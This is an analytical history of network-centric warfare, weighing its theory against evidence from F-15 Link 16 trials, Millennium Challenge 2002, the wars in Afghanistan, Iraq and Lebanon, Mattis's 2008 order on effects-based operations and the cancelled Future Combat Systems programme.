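According to the theory of network-centric warfare, a networked force shares information better. This improves the information and gives people *shared awareness*, a common understanding of what is happening around them. Units can then coordinate with each other without waiting for orders, which is called *self-synchronisation*. As a result, they should act faster and fight more effectively.

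Whether a network improves information sharing is mostly an engineering question. The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, probably the book's most solid example, passed radar data between ships precisely enough for one ship to fire at a missile that its own radar had not detected. This is useful when one ship's radar detects a low-flying cruise missile but another ship is in a better position to shoot it.

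Shared awareness is harder, because it exists in people's heads. Two captains can look at the same screen and disagree because one expects an attack and the other expects a fishing boat. Alberts and colleagues accept that a common picture does not mean everyone sees the same thing in the same way, and ask only that the people concerned get the same key information in time. But the rest of the chain depends on common understanding, which is a stronger condition.

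Self-synchronisation also needs rules about what each unit should do in a given situation. In the simplest case, supply, tanks automatically report how much fuel and ammunition they have left, and the supply unit follows an agreed rule for when to send more, so the lorries can set out before anyone asks. The most ambitious evidence came from Fleet Battle Experiment Delta, an exercise in Korea in October 1998 that mixed real and simulated forces to stop hundreds of boats carrying North Korean commandos. Army helicopters and Navy aircraft shared one picture of the boats and coordinated their attacks from the bottom up. Alberts and colleagues report that about a tenth as many boats got through as with the usual methods, and that the operation took half the time.

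The theory then expects faster action to decide the war. Cebrowski and Garstka called this *lockout*. They argued that destroying half of something important to the enemy at the outset would also destroy the enemy's strategy. A Pentagon analysis of attacks on anti-aircraft missile sites seemed to show how this might happen. When aircraft worked separately, the operators of the sites were cautious, but almost all the sites survived. Networking the aircraft improved the results, and when planners also brought in the Army's long-range missiles, the force destroyed virtually every site. Because that last version added missiles as well as a network, it does not show how much the network contributed.

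The book goes on to make the larger claims that networks would let the United States replace attrition with "shock and awe", and that better awareness could prevent disasters such as the deaths of 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993 or the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The embassy is an odd example because American officials blamed that bombing on a wrong location in their own targeting data, which a faster network would have sent to more people sooner.

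### Dell and Metcalfe's law

Much of the theory came from business. In the late 1990s the computer maker Dell built machines only after customers ordered them, and shared the orders with suppliers almost as they arrived. It could therefore hold as little as 11 days' stock of some components, while some competitors held more than five times as much. Alberts and colleagues describe this as substituting information for inventory. They hoped armies could likewise substitute information for troops and supplies.

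They warn against copying business wholesale and treat its lessons as hypotheses to test. But Dell's customers wanted Dell to know what they needed, its suppliers benefited from accurate data, and its competitors did not jam its communications. By contrast, an enemy battalion hides, sends false signals and tries to destroy whatever is watching it.

The theory also borrowed *Metcalfe's law*, named after Robert Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet technology for connecting computers. The law compares a network's cost, which rises in proportion to the number of members, with its potential value, which rises with the square of that number. The reasoning is a simple count. In a network of N members, each can contact N − 1 others, so there are N(N − 1)/2 possible links. Ten radios have 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible links, and twenty have 20 × 19 / 2 = 190. Doubling the number of radios slightly more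 than quadruples the number of links. (Alberts and colleagues count each direction separately, which gives 90 and 380 but the same rate of growth. They call this growth exponential, which is a mistake, since exponential growth would be far faster.)

Doubling a networked force from ten tank crews to twenty roughly quadruples the number of possible links, but this does not show that its combat power quadruples, because a possible link is only an opportunity to send a message. If each crew can use five messages a minute, ten crews can use 50 and twenty can use 100, so the number of useful messages only doubles. Each crew also has to pick out its five useful messages from 19 senders instead of nine, which is much the same problem the Pentomic colonel had with too many companies on the radio. Some links will also carry mistakes, and the larger force has only twice as many guns.

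Alberts and colleagues knew most of this. In an appendix they list the law's assumptions, including that every exchange has value and that all exchanges are equally valuable, and call the result "a gross oversimplification". The law would give the same value to a network of fax machines and an equally large network of people with email. They conclude that a network's value depends on the quality and timing of its information and on what people do with it. This is sensible, but it no longer relies on the square of the network's size. Nothing else in the theory predicts how much stronger a networked force will be, so that has to be measured in trials.

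### From an article to Pentagon policy

Donald Rumsfeld became defence secretary in January 2001, intending to transform the armed forces. Congress had already ordered a report on network-centric warfare, and the Department of Defense used the report to connect the theory to its transformation plans and to *Joint Vision 2020*. In October 2001 Rumsfeld set up the Office of Force Transformation and made Cebrowski, who had just retired from the Navy, its director. Garstka became an assistant director. Elizabeth Book, reporting on the theory's pioneers in their senior Pentagon posts, described network-centric warfare as still "more of an academic concept than an operational reality".

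The new office gave the theory influence over spending. Rumsfeld's planning guidance of 2003 required the services to write transformation plans, which Cebrowski's office reviewed, and the Army was already designing Future Combat Systems, a family of vehicles that would depend on a network. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Net-Centric Case Studies Peer Through the Blue Screen of War*, the office also sponsored more than 15 case studies of networked forces in exercises, combat and peacekeeping. The people who had proposed the theory were now paying for the research that would test it. This is a reason to look closely at how each study was done, though it does not make the research wrong.

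The claims for network-centric warfare grew broader. In 1999 it was a "concept of operations". By January 2005 it was an "emerging theory of war in the information age", a phrase that the US Army War College's *Network Centric Warfare* quotes from the Office of Force Transformation's booklet, *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*. In the booklet, Cebrowski cited progress in Afghanistan and Iraq. A 2004 Route Fifty profile of Garstka was already headlined *Net-centric approach proven in Iraq*.

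Advocates of network-centric warfare included peacekeeping in their claims fairly early. In 1999, Alberts and colleagues wrote that network-centric ideas had proved useful in "operations other than war", though they conceded that American systems for collecting information were not designed for such work. Two of their three examples, Desert Fox in Iraq and Deliberate Force in Bosnia, were bombing campaigns. In *Doomed to Fail* (2002), John Gentry, a retired Army reserve officer who had served in Bosnia, argued that the limitation was fundamental because sensors track physical things and cannot identify people's motives or measure their emotions. Radar, for example, does little to help peacekeepers predict a riot. A much smaller claim than a new theory of war still holds, which is that patrols can benefit from sharing maps and reports.

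### Fighters with and without Link 16

The best evidence for network-centric warfare comes from a trial that predates the theory. In the mid-1990s the US Air Force, at the request of Congress, compared F-15 fighters with a data link called Link 16 to F-15s with only voice radio. In both cases an AWACS, a large radar aircraft that watches a wide area, directed the fighters. They fought mock battles by day and night, from two against two up to eight against sixteen. Pilots flew more than 12,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft). The opposing "Red" side kept the same capabilities throughout.

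By day, the F-15s with voice radio shot down 3.10 Red aircraft for every one they lost. The same aircraft with Link 16, which added a radio and a screen, shot down 8.11. At night the figures were 3.62 and 9.40. For every 100 Red aircraft they shot down by day, the F-15s lost about 32 of their own without the link and 12 with it.

The Air Force's figures did not show how the link had made the difference. The Office of Force Transformation and another Pentagon office asked RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, to find out. RAND's *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005) reconstructs the opening of a typical fight between four F-15s and four Red fighters.

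With voice radio, an AWACS controller can read out the positions of about three aircraft every ten seconds. Reading out all nine aircraft in the fight, counting the AWACS, takes about 30 seconds. A fighter flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in ten seconds, and RAND treats any report more than ten seconds old as useless. Pilots also have to turn the words into a mental map and keep correcting it while they fly and listen. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, each able to carry one aircraft's position, and the positions appear on a screen in every cockpit.

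The pilots RAND interviewed said Link 16 saved them a great deal of time and let them fight differently. Normally, one pilot in each pair attacks while the other, the wingman, keeps watch. With Link 16 the wingman could attack too, because both pilots already knew where the threats were. Pilots could also line up an attack before their own radar had found the target, and one F-15 could chase a Red fighter towards other F-15s waiting with their radars off. RAND treats that ambush as a small case of self-synchronisation.

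The study also undermines the argument from Metcalfe's law. Five aircraft form ten possible pairs, and the voice radios already connected every pair. Link 16 added no aircraft and no links, yet the F-15s did about 2.6 times as well with it. The improvement came from the speed and accuracy of the information, and from how skilled pilots used it.

RAND gave each step in the causal chain a score from 0 to 1 for both groups of F-15s. Some scores are based on much more evidence than others.

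| Step in the chain | Voice only | With Link 16 | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networking | 0.16 | 0.74 | Technical capabilities of the two systems |
| Shared information | 0.15 | 1.00 | Calculation for one illustrative fight |
| Individual awareness | 0.45 | 0.91 | Calculation from the information scores |
| Decisions | 0.20 | 1.00 | Judgement about which tactics the awareness would allow |
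| Effectiveness | 0.38 | 1.00 | Kill ratios from the mock battles |

The first and last rows are well supported by the equipment's specifications and the results of thousands of flights. The middle rows are much weaker. RAND calculated awareness from information, so its scores cannot show whether better information produced better awareness. Nobody recorded the pilots' decisions, and the account of what happened in the cockpit comes from formal interviews with two pilots and conversations with four more. RAND acknowledges that it lacked data for some steps but still concludes that the case validated the theory's overall claims for air combat. Garstka monitored the project for the Office of Force Transformation, and RAND thanks him and Alberts for substantial contributions.

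The interviews are plausible, and it is hard to think of another explanation for so large a gain. The more serious doubt is how far the result applies elsewhere, because air combat suits a network unusually well. It involves few objects, they show up on radar against an empty sky, and every pilot wants the same few facts about them. In RAND's example, the AWACS could see the whole area. Red also stayed the same while the F-15s changed, so the trials could not show how an opponent would adapt. RAND recommended studying more complicated cases next, including missions that lack the clarity of air combat.

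### The Stryker brigade

Ground combat was a harder test. The Stryker brigade was a new Army unit of infantry in eight-wheeled armoured vehicles with digital communications. RAND studied one in an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana in May 2003 and compared it with a light infantry brigade without the digital network. Aviation Week's *SBCT exercise showed benefits of net-centric operation, RAND says* reported that the Stryker brigade had a better network, a significant information advantage and greater effectiveness.

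This supports the theory, but less strongly than the F-15 trials do. The Air Force compared nearly identical aircraft, so the data link was the obvious cause of the difference. But the two brigades differed in many ways. The Stryker brigade had armoured vehicles and more scouts as well as the network, and armour alone helps infantry survive and move. It is difficult to tell from one exercise how much each contributed.

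The same difficulty affects *Networked forces in stability operations* (2007), a RAND comparison of two Stryker brigades with the 101st Airborne Division, which had few digital links. All three units served in northern Iraq, but at different times between 2003 and 2005, so the conflict changed between deployments as well as the equipment.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Gentry had also argued that networks would be easy to attack or evade. A Russian company was selling a jammer for satellite navigation signals for less than $4,000. In January 2000 a computer failure, not an enemy attack, had virtually shut down the headquarters of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, for more than three days. Fighters who dispersed among civilians and stayed off the radio would be almost invisible to American sensors. Gentry did not estimate how much such measures would reduce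 American effectiveness, but a war game in the summer of 2002 gave some indication.

Millennium Challenge 2002 combined live troops with computer simulation, cost about $250 million, and involved more than 13,000 people over about three weeks. US Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways for the services to fight together, ran it to try out several ideas. One was *effects-based operations*, in which planners treat the enemy as a system and choose strikes for the chain of effects they expect. The American side, Blue, had a shared picture of the battle and software for planning together. Joint Forces Command chose Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who had complained about information dominance in Somalia, to lead Red, a fictional Persian Gulf state.

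After Blue sent an ultimatum, Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. Red passed orders by motorcycle courier and launched aircraft with light signals, so Blue had little radio traffic to intercept. Small boats tracked the American fleet. Red then fired a salvo of cruise missiles too large for the ships' defences to handle, and followed it with boats on suicide missions. By the most common count, Red sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier and most of the vessels carrying the landing force. A real attack of that kind might have killed 20,000 people.

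The controllers refloated the fleet and restarted the game, but with restrictions on Red. They told Van Riper's side to switch on air-defence radars where Blue could destroy them, and not to fire on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper gave up command of Red partway through and later complained in public that the controllers had settled the result in advance. He objected mainly to what came after the refloating. He feared that Joint Forces Command would declare its new concepts validated, although no opponent free to choose its own tactics had tested them, and that American troops would then rely on them in a war.

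General William Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, and other senior officers replied that the event was an experiment with many purposes. Thousands of real paratroopers and Marines had fixed dates to practise landings, which needed a fleet. Stopping after the first battle would have wasted most of the money and taught nothing about the later stages.

This was a good reason to refloat the ships, but a poor one for ordering Red to reveal its radars if the purpose was to find out whether Blue's methods worked. Joint Forces Command's own report later acknowledged that the controllers had constrained Red until the ending was effectively scripted. Van Riper's victory is also limited as evidence, because it took place partly inside a computer model, and a real fleet that expected such an attack might have stayed further from the coast. Still, the early days of the game showed that an opponent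 could get round a very good information system with fairly old methods. The rest of the game could not show whether Blue would have learned to respond.

### Vego's criticism and the proponents' answer

Milan Vego, a professor at the US Naval War College, made the fullest case against the theory in *The NCW illusion* (Armed Forces Journal, 2007). By then the United States had fought in Afghanistan and Iraq, and Vego argued that networked forces had proved themselves only against weak and passive opponents. The theory's supporters had nevertheless extended it to peacekeeping, deterrence and counterterrorism.

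Vego objected most to the idea that information could replace large numbers of troops. Supporters expected small, dispersed forces to win quickly, with supplies arriving just in time and few or no reserves. Commanders keep reserves because plans go wrong, and information alone can't deal with a surprise. Vego compared this thinking with German general Alfred von Schlieffen's 1905 plan to defeat France in one great blow. Schlieffen had relied too heavily on speed and rejected reserves behind the front, and the German army had trouble in 1914 when events did not follow the plan. Advocates of air power and tanks in the 1920s had also expected technology to make large armies unnecessary. Vego's underlying complaint was that supporters focused almost entirely on information and technology, although wars also depend on human factors that nobody can measure.

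Alberts and colleagues had answered several of these points in advance. They accepted that war would always have friction, but argued that a network would still reduce uncertainty. They thought that even with poor information, units that agree on what they do and don't know are better off than units in "isolated ignorance". They said that faster decisions could sometimes be harmful, and that a network allowed commanders to decide faster without forcing them to. They also said that better awareness could not make up for having too few weapons or the wrong ones.

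Supporters, including AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, also pointed to a real war in Afghanistan, where new connections between old platforms let special forces on the ground share precise information with aircraft overhead. The Taliban were a weak opponent, as Vego said, but the example shows that a network can make existing weapons more useful.

Vego directs some criticism at the least careful supporters without naming them. The Lexington Institute's *The Challenge and Promise of Network-Centric Warfare* likewise blamed "sometimes grandiose language" for making the idea look like a cure for everything. The careful version of the theory withstands most of Vego's objections, but only because its claims are much more modest. "Better than isolated ignorance" is a good argument for buying radios, but not for concluding that a government can safely send fewer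 troops.

Neither the theory nor the trials settled whether networks would leave American forces more exposed. Alberts and colleagues wrote in 1999 that nobody knew, and they recommended attacking any proposed network in tests to find out. But the Red pilots in the F-15 trials did not adapt, and the controllers of Millennium Challenge changed the rules when Van Riper did.

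## The doctrines at war in Afghanistan, Iraq and Lebanon, 2001 to 2009

Controllers told the Red side in Millennium Challenge to switch on its radars, but real enemies did not have to follow such instructions. The United States first used its new methods against the Taliban, the Islamist movement that governed most of Afghanistan, and their guests al-Qaeda, the group that carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001.

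### Afghanistan

American aircraft began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, with limited results at first because the country had few large fixed targets. In mid-October, small teams of special forces joined the Northern Alliance, a group of Afghan militias that had made little headway against the Taliban in six years of civil war. One team travelled on mountain ponies. The teams watched Taliban positions from the hills and radioed the locations to aircraft, which dropped guided bombs on them. The Taliban lost the northern city of Mazar-e-Sharif on 10 November, the capital Kabul on 13 November, and their stronghold Kandahar on 6 December.

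This combination of special forces, precision bombs and local allies became known as the *Afghan model*, and some Pentagon officials wanted to use it against Iraq. If it worked everywhere, the United States could win wars with very little of its own army. Andres, Wills and Griffith (2005) argued for the model in *Winning With Allies*, writing that about 50 special forces soldiers had done what planners thought would take 50,000 American ground troops.

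*Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* (Biddle, 2002) used interviews with 46 American participants and a visit to one of the battlefields to assess the effects of the bombing. In October the bombs did most of the damage. Afghan Taliban soldiers stood on ridge tops, where American teams could spot them from up to 10 kilometres away, and came out to inspect the bomb craters while the teams were still watching. As late as 18 November, a Taliban column drove up an open road to retake the town of Tarin Kowt. The local militia was ready to run, but air strikes wrecked the column.

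The Taliban began to adapt about two weeks into the bombing, and by 22 October they were smearing their vehicles with mud. The foreign fighters of al-Qaeda, who were better trained and more determined than the Afghans, went much further, using covered trenches, dummy positions and radio silence. At the village of Bai Beche, American aircraft bombed their trenches for more than two days, but enough defenders survived to stop the Northern Alliance's first attack. In a second attack on 5 November, horsemen arrived close behind the bombs, overran the defenders and opened the road to Mazar-e-Sharif. South of Kandahar in December, al-Qaeda fighters crept along dry stream beds to within 100 to 200 metres of American and allied positions before anyone saw them.

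In March 2002, during Operation Anaconda, American infantry attacked al-Qaeda in the Shah-i-Kot valley. The battlefield was about ten kilometres by ten, and the Americans searched it beforehand with every sensor they could get. They found fewer than half of al-Qaeda's positions before their troops ran into them. One command post had five craters from satellite-guided bombs around it, and its garrison was still fighting when the infantry arrived.

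Biddle concluded that the Afghan campaign had been a fairly ordinary war between two land armies, one of which had extraordinarily good fire support. Ground troops still had to advance on the defenders who survived the bombing, and a few survivors with automatic weapons can stop badly trained troops. The Northern Alliance could make these advances because its soldiers were about as good as most of their opponents. Biddle also rejected the view that the Taliban fell because Afghan fighters change sides easily, because most of the defections came after the battle of Bai Beche, when the Taliban were already losing.

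Andres and colleagues thought military planners had been too quick to dismiss the model, and they pointed to northern Iraq in 2003, where special forces and Kurdish fighters used it again. In their view, the ally need not be very good, because aircraft can bomb an enemy that gathers to stop the ally's advance, and an enemy that scatters cannot hold ground. Biddle (2005), in *Allies, Airpower, and Modern Warfare*, looked at the same two wars and found the model extremely lethal where allies matched their enemies in skill and motivation. Allies who did not match them could not take advantage of the bombing.

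Two wars against weak armies are not enough evidence to determine how much skill an ally needs. But comparing 50 soldiers with 50,000 makes the model look better than it was, because it leaves out the thousands of Afghans who did the ground fighting.

The doctrine held up in Afghanistan on capability and use. The bombs destroyed what people could find, and small teams with radios directed them very well. The doctrine held up only partly on contest, since al-Qaeda adapted well within weeks but still lost the battles. The outcome was worse than it looked in 2002. The Taliban government fell, but many al-Qaeda fighters, probably including their leader, Osama bin Laden, escaped from the mountains at Tora Bora when the Afghan allies did not press their attack. Andres and colleagues had expected that relying on Afghans would make it easier for the country to become stable and democratic, but the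 Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021.

### The invasion of Iraq

American and allied troops invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 and overthrew Saddam Hussein in three weeks. They had far more information than in the 1991 war. Headquarters in Qatar and Kuwait had 42 times the bandwidth available in 1991, according to MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004), and many in the Pentagon took this as a reason to send a much smaller force.

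The biggest Iraqi counterattack came at Objective Peach, the American name for a bridge over the Euphrates about 30 kilometres southwest of Baghdad. Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's battalion took the bridge on 2 April without knowing what was defending it. That night Marcone received one useful report, an intercepted message that a single Iraqi brigade was moving south from the airport. At three in the morning three brigades attacked, with 25 to 30 tanks, 70 to 80 armoured personnel carriers and between 5,000 and 10,000 soldiers. Marcone had 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 lighter fighting vehicles. "We got nothing until they slammed into us," he said. The Iraqis had made no special effort to hide, and were moving in the kind of armoured mass that the sensors were meant to find.

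The Americans won easily, but their network failed. Satellite and aircraft images reached the front through microwave relays, which worked only when they were standing still and in line of sight of each other, and the army was moving too fast for that. One brigade's intelligence staff would drive for some hours, stop, put up the antenna and start downloading, and then the computers would lock up for ten to twelve hours. On three occasions Iraqis attacked American vehicles that had stopped to receive intelligence. Meanwhile, headquarters in Qatar and Kuwait had so much data that they sometimes refused to accept more. Walter Perry, a RAND researcher, called this a "digital divide". Division headquarters and above could see the battlefield well enough, but front-line commanders all told him they could not.

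The network's supporters could point to successes. At least 2,500 vehicles carried a tracking device called Blue Force Tracker, which showed commanders where their own units were. Its text messages were sometimes the only way to reach those units. During a blinding sandstorm in late March, a radar aircraft spotted a Republican Guard unit on the move, and bombers attacked it with satellite-guided bombs. Cebrowski noted that more than half of the air missions took off without a target and received one in flight.

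John Arquilla, an expert on unconventional warfare, blamed the troubles on a chain of command that sent information up to headquarters and back down. In Afghanistan, by contrast, a pilot had noticed lights in the mountains, special forces nearby had identified a Taliban convoy, and a bomber had hit it within minutes, without a general making the decisions. His argument about how the technology was used is good, but it doesn't explain the trouble with the relays, which could not have served a moving army however its officers were organised.

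### Iraqi errors and American technology

If the network did not save Marcone's battalion, the explanation may lie in the work of a team Biddle led at the US Army War College to study the invasion. He previewed its findings to Congress in October 2003, at a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). Fewer than one in every 2,300 coalition troops had died in action, a very low rate for an armoured campaign, which Biddle attributed to a combination of American strength and Iraqi failure.

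Some of what went well had little to do with American strength. The Iraqis made little attempt to sabotage their oil fields, though many people thought the speed of the advance had saved the fields. In the main part of the southern Rumaila field, the Iraqis had prepared only 22 of 250 wells for demolition, and they set off nine. At Kirkuk in the north, they had more than three weeks and blew up none. Somebody had even piled earth around some of the wells to protect them from the fighting.

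The finished study, *Toppling Saddam* (2004), by Biddle and six colleagues, extended the argument to combat. On 3 April, at Objective Montgomery, Republican Guard tanks fired at least 16 rounds at the exposed sides of American vehicles from as little as 800 metres. All missed, and the nearest fell 25 metres short. In the year before the war, each soldier in one elite Guard division had fired ten live rounds in training, compared with the well over 2,000 an American infantry soldier would normally fire. Elsewhere, Iraqi paramilitaries in pickup trucks charged tanks. Because he feared a coup, Saddam kept the Guard divisions out of Baghdad, where buildings would have protected them best.

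The Iraqi mistakes and the American technology magnified each other's effects, as in Biddle's simulations of the battle of 73 Easting. A badly placed tank whose crew keeps missing gives an opponent a clear target and time to shoot, and an opponent with a modern gun and thermal sight seldom needs more than one shot.

The team's evidence should be treated with some caution because part of it came from captured Iraqi officers, who had reasons to say that their men had never wanted to fight. But the desertions support the officers' account. In one battalion of 520 soldiers, 90 left before the bombing started, and only 150 remained when the commander surrendered. RAND, which drew on interviews and interrogations of senior Iraqi officials, also sought to explain why the resistance was so weak. Krepinevich told the House Armed Services Committee that the German army of 1940 would have beaten the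 Iraqis of 2003 easily.

The invasion gives the doctrines' critics reason to grant that networked forces with precision weapons could destroy a weak regular army quickly, with few losses and less damage than earlier methods would have done. Krepinevich testified that air forces dropped 210,000 unguided bombs in the 1991 war and 5,000 in this one. Whether networked forces could do the same to a strong army remained untested.

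### Sensors against insurgents

*On Point*, the Army's history of the invasion of Iraq from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, warned that the coalition had removed the regime but "has not achieved the strategic goal of the campaign". Pentagon planners had assumed they might need as few as 35,000 American troops there by the autumn of 2003. In January 2005 there were 150,000 (Hendrickson and Tucker 2005, *Revisions in Need of Revising*), and they were fighting an insurgency the planners had not taken seriously.

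Signs of the problem had appeared during the invasion. Robert Scales, a retired general, told the House committee about a commander who crossed the border with "near perfect situational awareness" and knew the position of virtually every tank in one Iraqi division. But the enemy who attacked his troops came in pickups and sport utility vehicles, armed with rocket-propelled grenades. He reached Baghdad with plenty of anti-tank rounds and almost no machine-gun ammunition. Another commander told Scales that his worst shortage had been of translators.

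A sensor can find a tank because a tank is large, hot and made of metal, and only armies drive them. An insurgent's car looks like any other car in the street, and sensors cannot detect motives, as Gentry had warned in 2002. The Americans needed to know who had planted a bomb, who had paid for it and why the neighbours had said nothing, and people who trusted them could answer these questions far better than aircraft could. Krepinevich told the committee that about 80 per cent of American airborne surveillance was already in the region during the invasion. Sending the rest would have added little.

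In the case of roadside bombs, information could even increase the demand for troops. American drones carried radars that could detect small disturbances in the soil where someone might have buried a bomb or its trigger wire. Greenwood and Savage (2024) note in *Technology and the Nature of War* that there were thousands of these disturbances and too few troops and aircraft to inspect them all.

Networked forces did become very good at hunting individuals. Schroden (2026), in *What Have We Learned from the 9/11 Wars?*, describes how General Stanley McChrystal's counterterrorism task force learned to raid a house, search it for leads to new targets, and raid again, increasing its pace from several raids a week to ten or more a night. The raids badly weakened al-Qaeda, which in Afghanistan was small, hierarchical and mostly foreign. The Taliban were 30 to 50 times larger, decentralised and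 Afghan. American forces killed thousands of their commanders, but the movement kept growing. Public estimates of how often raids and strikes found the intended person ranged from 50 to 95 per cent, so the task force also regularly attacked the homes of people who had little to do with either group. Schroden traces the failure against the Taliban to a theory designed for physical systems such as electrical grids, whose behaviour engineers can predict.

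Some of these failures may have been failures of policy rather than doctrine. Nobody designed network-centric warfare to govern a country. In May 2003 American officials disbanded the Iraqi army and barred many members of Saddam's party from public jobs, and better communications would not have undone either decision. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* holds that network-centric warfare "didn't exactly fail" but relied on too simple an idea of information, especially against insurgents. Hendrickson and Tucker go further in excusing the planners, arguing that the worst problems, including the lawlessness and the insurgency, were almost inevitable once the United States had invaded, and that no plan would have solved them.

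The defence is partly right, but the doctrine had influenced the policy. If information can replace large numbers of troops, a small invasion force looks sufficient, and General Eric Shinseki's pre-war estimate that an occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers looks old-fashioned. Echevarria (2004) argued in *Toward an American Way of War* that Americans had a way of battle but not yet a way of war, because they gave little thought to turning victories into lasting political results. On that reading, the doctrine's claim about outcomes failed in Iraq less because it predicted wrongly than because it assumed that political results would follow from military victory. More troops might not have prevented the insurgency, but the doctrine made it easier not to ask whether they would.

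### Lebanon, 2006

Effects-based operations, an idea Joint Forces Command had tried out in Millennium Challenge, had a harder test in Lebanon. A simple chain of effects starts with the bombing of an air-defence command centre. Without directions from the centre, the missile crews can no longer work together, and aircraft can fly past them. Planners can check each step in that chain. A plan to bomb a country's roads and bridges so that its government turns against a militia, and the militia gives in, has the same form, but its later steps depend on what frightened and angry people decide to do. World Politics Review, following the analyst Adam Elkus, traces the doctrine back to the airpower theorists of the 1920s, who thought they could calculate the bombs needed to make a society collapse.

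The Israeli army had its own version, *systemic operational design*, which a research institute led by the retired general Shimon Naveh developed in the 1990s and early 2000s. It borrowed from architecture and French philosophy, and taught commanders to see the enemy as a system and look for ways to disrupt its logic. In April 2006 the army adopted a new operating concept written in this language, which many officers couldn't understand. The army's chief of staff, Dan Halutz, was a former fighter pilot and air force commander.

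On 12 July 2006, Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese party and armed movement, crossed the border and captured two Israeli soldiers. Israel responded the same day. Drawing on years of intelligence work, its aircraft destroyed most of Hezbollah's longer-range rockets early in the war. They also struck Hezbollah's headquarters, Beirut's airport, and roads and bridges to put pressure on Hezbollah and the Lebanese government. But most of Hezbollah's arsenal consisted of simple short-range rockets that a few people could hide in an orchard and fire within minutes. The Israeli air force could not suppress them, just as the coalition had failed to find Iraq's Scud launchers in 1991. About 4,000 rockets landed in Israel in 34 days. Israel ordered a large ground offensive only a few days before the ceasefire.

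The Israeli government appointed a commission under a retired judge, Eliyahu Winograd, which reported in April 2007 and January 2008. It found that the government had gone to war without a detailed plan and without choosing between a short, hard blow from a distance and a large ground operation to change the situation in southern Lebanon. It faulted Halutz for not telling ministers how poorly prepared the ground forces were. The commission said that a militia of a few thousand had held out for weeks against the strongest army in the Middle East, which had complete control of the air.

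In *The 2006 Lebanon Campaign and the Future of Warfare* (2008), Biddle and Jeffrey Friedman used interviews with 36 Israeli participants to examine how Hezbollah had fought. Its fighters held prepared positions, often for hours under heavy fire, hid in terrain more than among civilians, and sometimes counterattacked, so they did not fight mainly like guerrillas. Hezbollah inflicted more Israeli casualties per fighter than any Arab army had in the wars of 1956, 1967, 1973 or 1982. Its weaknesses included poor shooting with small arms and trouble coordinating larger movements. The Iraqi evidence had lacked an enemy skilled enough to hide from precision weapons and still fight. Hezbollah was such an enemy, and the contest claim failed against it. Other writers made Hezbollah the model for hybrid warfare.

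It is less clear how much the doctrine was to blame. Israeli soldiers had spent years policing the Palestinian territories and had trained little for conventional war, so they would have struggled under any doctrine. Israel didn't get its two soldiers back alive, and Hezbollah rearmed. But Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said after the ceasefire that he would not have ordered the raid had he known it would lead to such a war, and the border stayed mostly quiet until 2023. Airpower's defenders reasonably count that as an effect, although not the one the planners had announced.

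### General Mattis's order

Joint Forces Command had done more than any other American command to promote effects-based operations. It had built elaborate procedures for mapping an enemy country as a network of linked points, so that staff officers could work out which ones to strike. James Mattis, a Marine general who had led troops in Afghanistan and Iraq, took over the command in late 2007. On 14 August 2008, he ordered it to stop using, sponsoring or exporting the concept.

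Mattis's main reason was that the concept wrongly assumed war is predictable. Planners could not foresee how leaders and societies would react, and they would never know the enemy as well as the method required. The procedures also moved decisions up to headquarters, produced slow and unclear orders, and used confusing vocabulary. Mattis cited Israel's experience in Lebanon as a warning. He still accepted that the approach could work for *closed systems*, such as a power grid, where planners can measure the effect of a strike.

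Air Force officers objected strongly. Paul Carpenter and William Andrews, in *Effects-based Operations: Combat Proven* (2009), argued that Mattis had rejected a sound idea along with Joint Forces Command's overgrown version of it. Deciding what a strike should achieve before choosing what to hit had served American planners well in 1991. All military plans, including those of the Marines, also depend on predictions about the enemy.

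The objection is correct as far as it goes, and Mattis conceded much of it by making an exception for closed systems. The two sides disagreed about how long a chain of predictions anyone should rely on, and the evidence favours Mattis. Air planners could reliably disable an air-defence network, but the predictions that failed in Lebanon and in the raids on the Taliban were about people. Mattis's order applied to only one command, and the Air Force continued to think in terms of effects.

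### Future Combat Systems

The US Army was building a whole force on the belief that information could replace armour. Its Future Combat Systems programme would link a family of light vehicles, robots, drones and sensors through one network. If crews could see the enemy first, they could strike from a distance or avoid the fight, so they would need less protection. Lighter vehicles could reach a distant war by cargo plane in days, while a 64-tonne tank usually had to go by sea. In 2004 the Army expected the programme to cost more than $100 billion, need at least 31 million lines of code and deliver a working system by 2014, according to MIT Technology Review.

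Cebrowski defended the shift to lighter vehicles by pointing out that heavy tanks need long fuel convoys, which an enemy can attack. The invasion force in Iraq used nine million litres of fuel a day. Stuart Johnson of the National Defense University warned that if the network broke down, troops would be left with small vehicles that are easier to destroy. The network did break down at Objective Peach, but Marcone's crews had heavy tanks. Roadside bombs were a bigger problem for the theory, because a buried bomb gives a crew no enemy to see first.

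The Army had spent about $18 billion on research and development for Future Combat Systems when the Pentagon formally cancelled the programme in June 2009. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, had said that spring that its vehicles did not reflect the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Government Accountability Office had also found that the Army started the programme in 2003 without settled requirements or mature technologies. As of early 2009, the first prototypes were not due for testing until 2013, after the Army was due to decide on production.

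RAND published its account of the causes in 2012. As Greenwood and Savage summarise it, the critical weakness was in combining the data. Software had to merge reports from a vast number of sensors automatically, removing duplicates and settling contradictions, to give every crew one reliable picture. Nobody could make software do this beyond an elementary level, and without the picture nothing made up for the missing armour. RAND also found that the Army had publicised the programme so heavily that it was difficult to back away from its promises once engineers understood what they involved.

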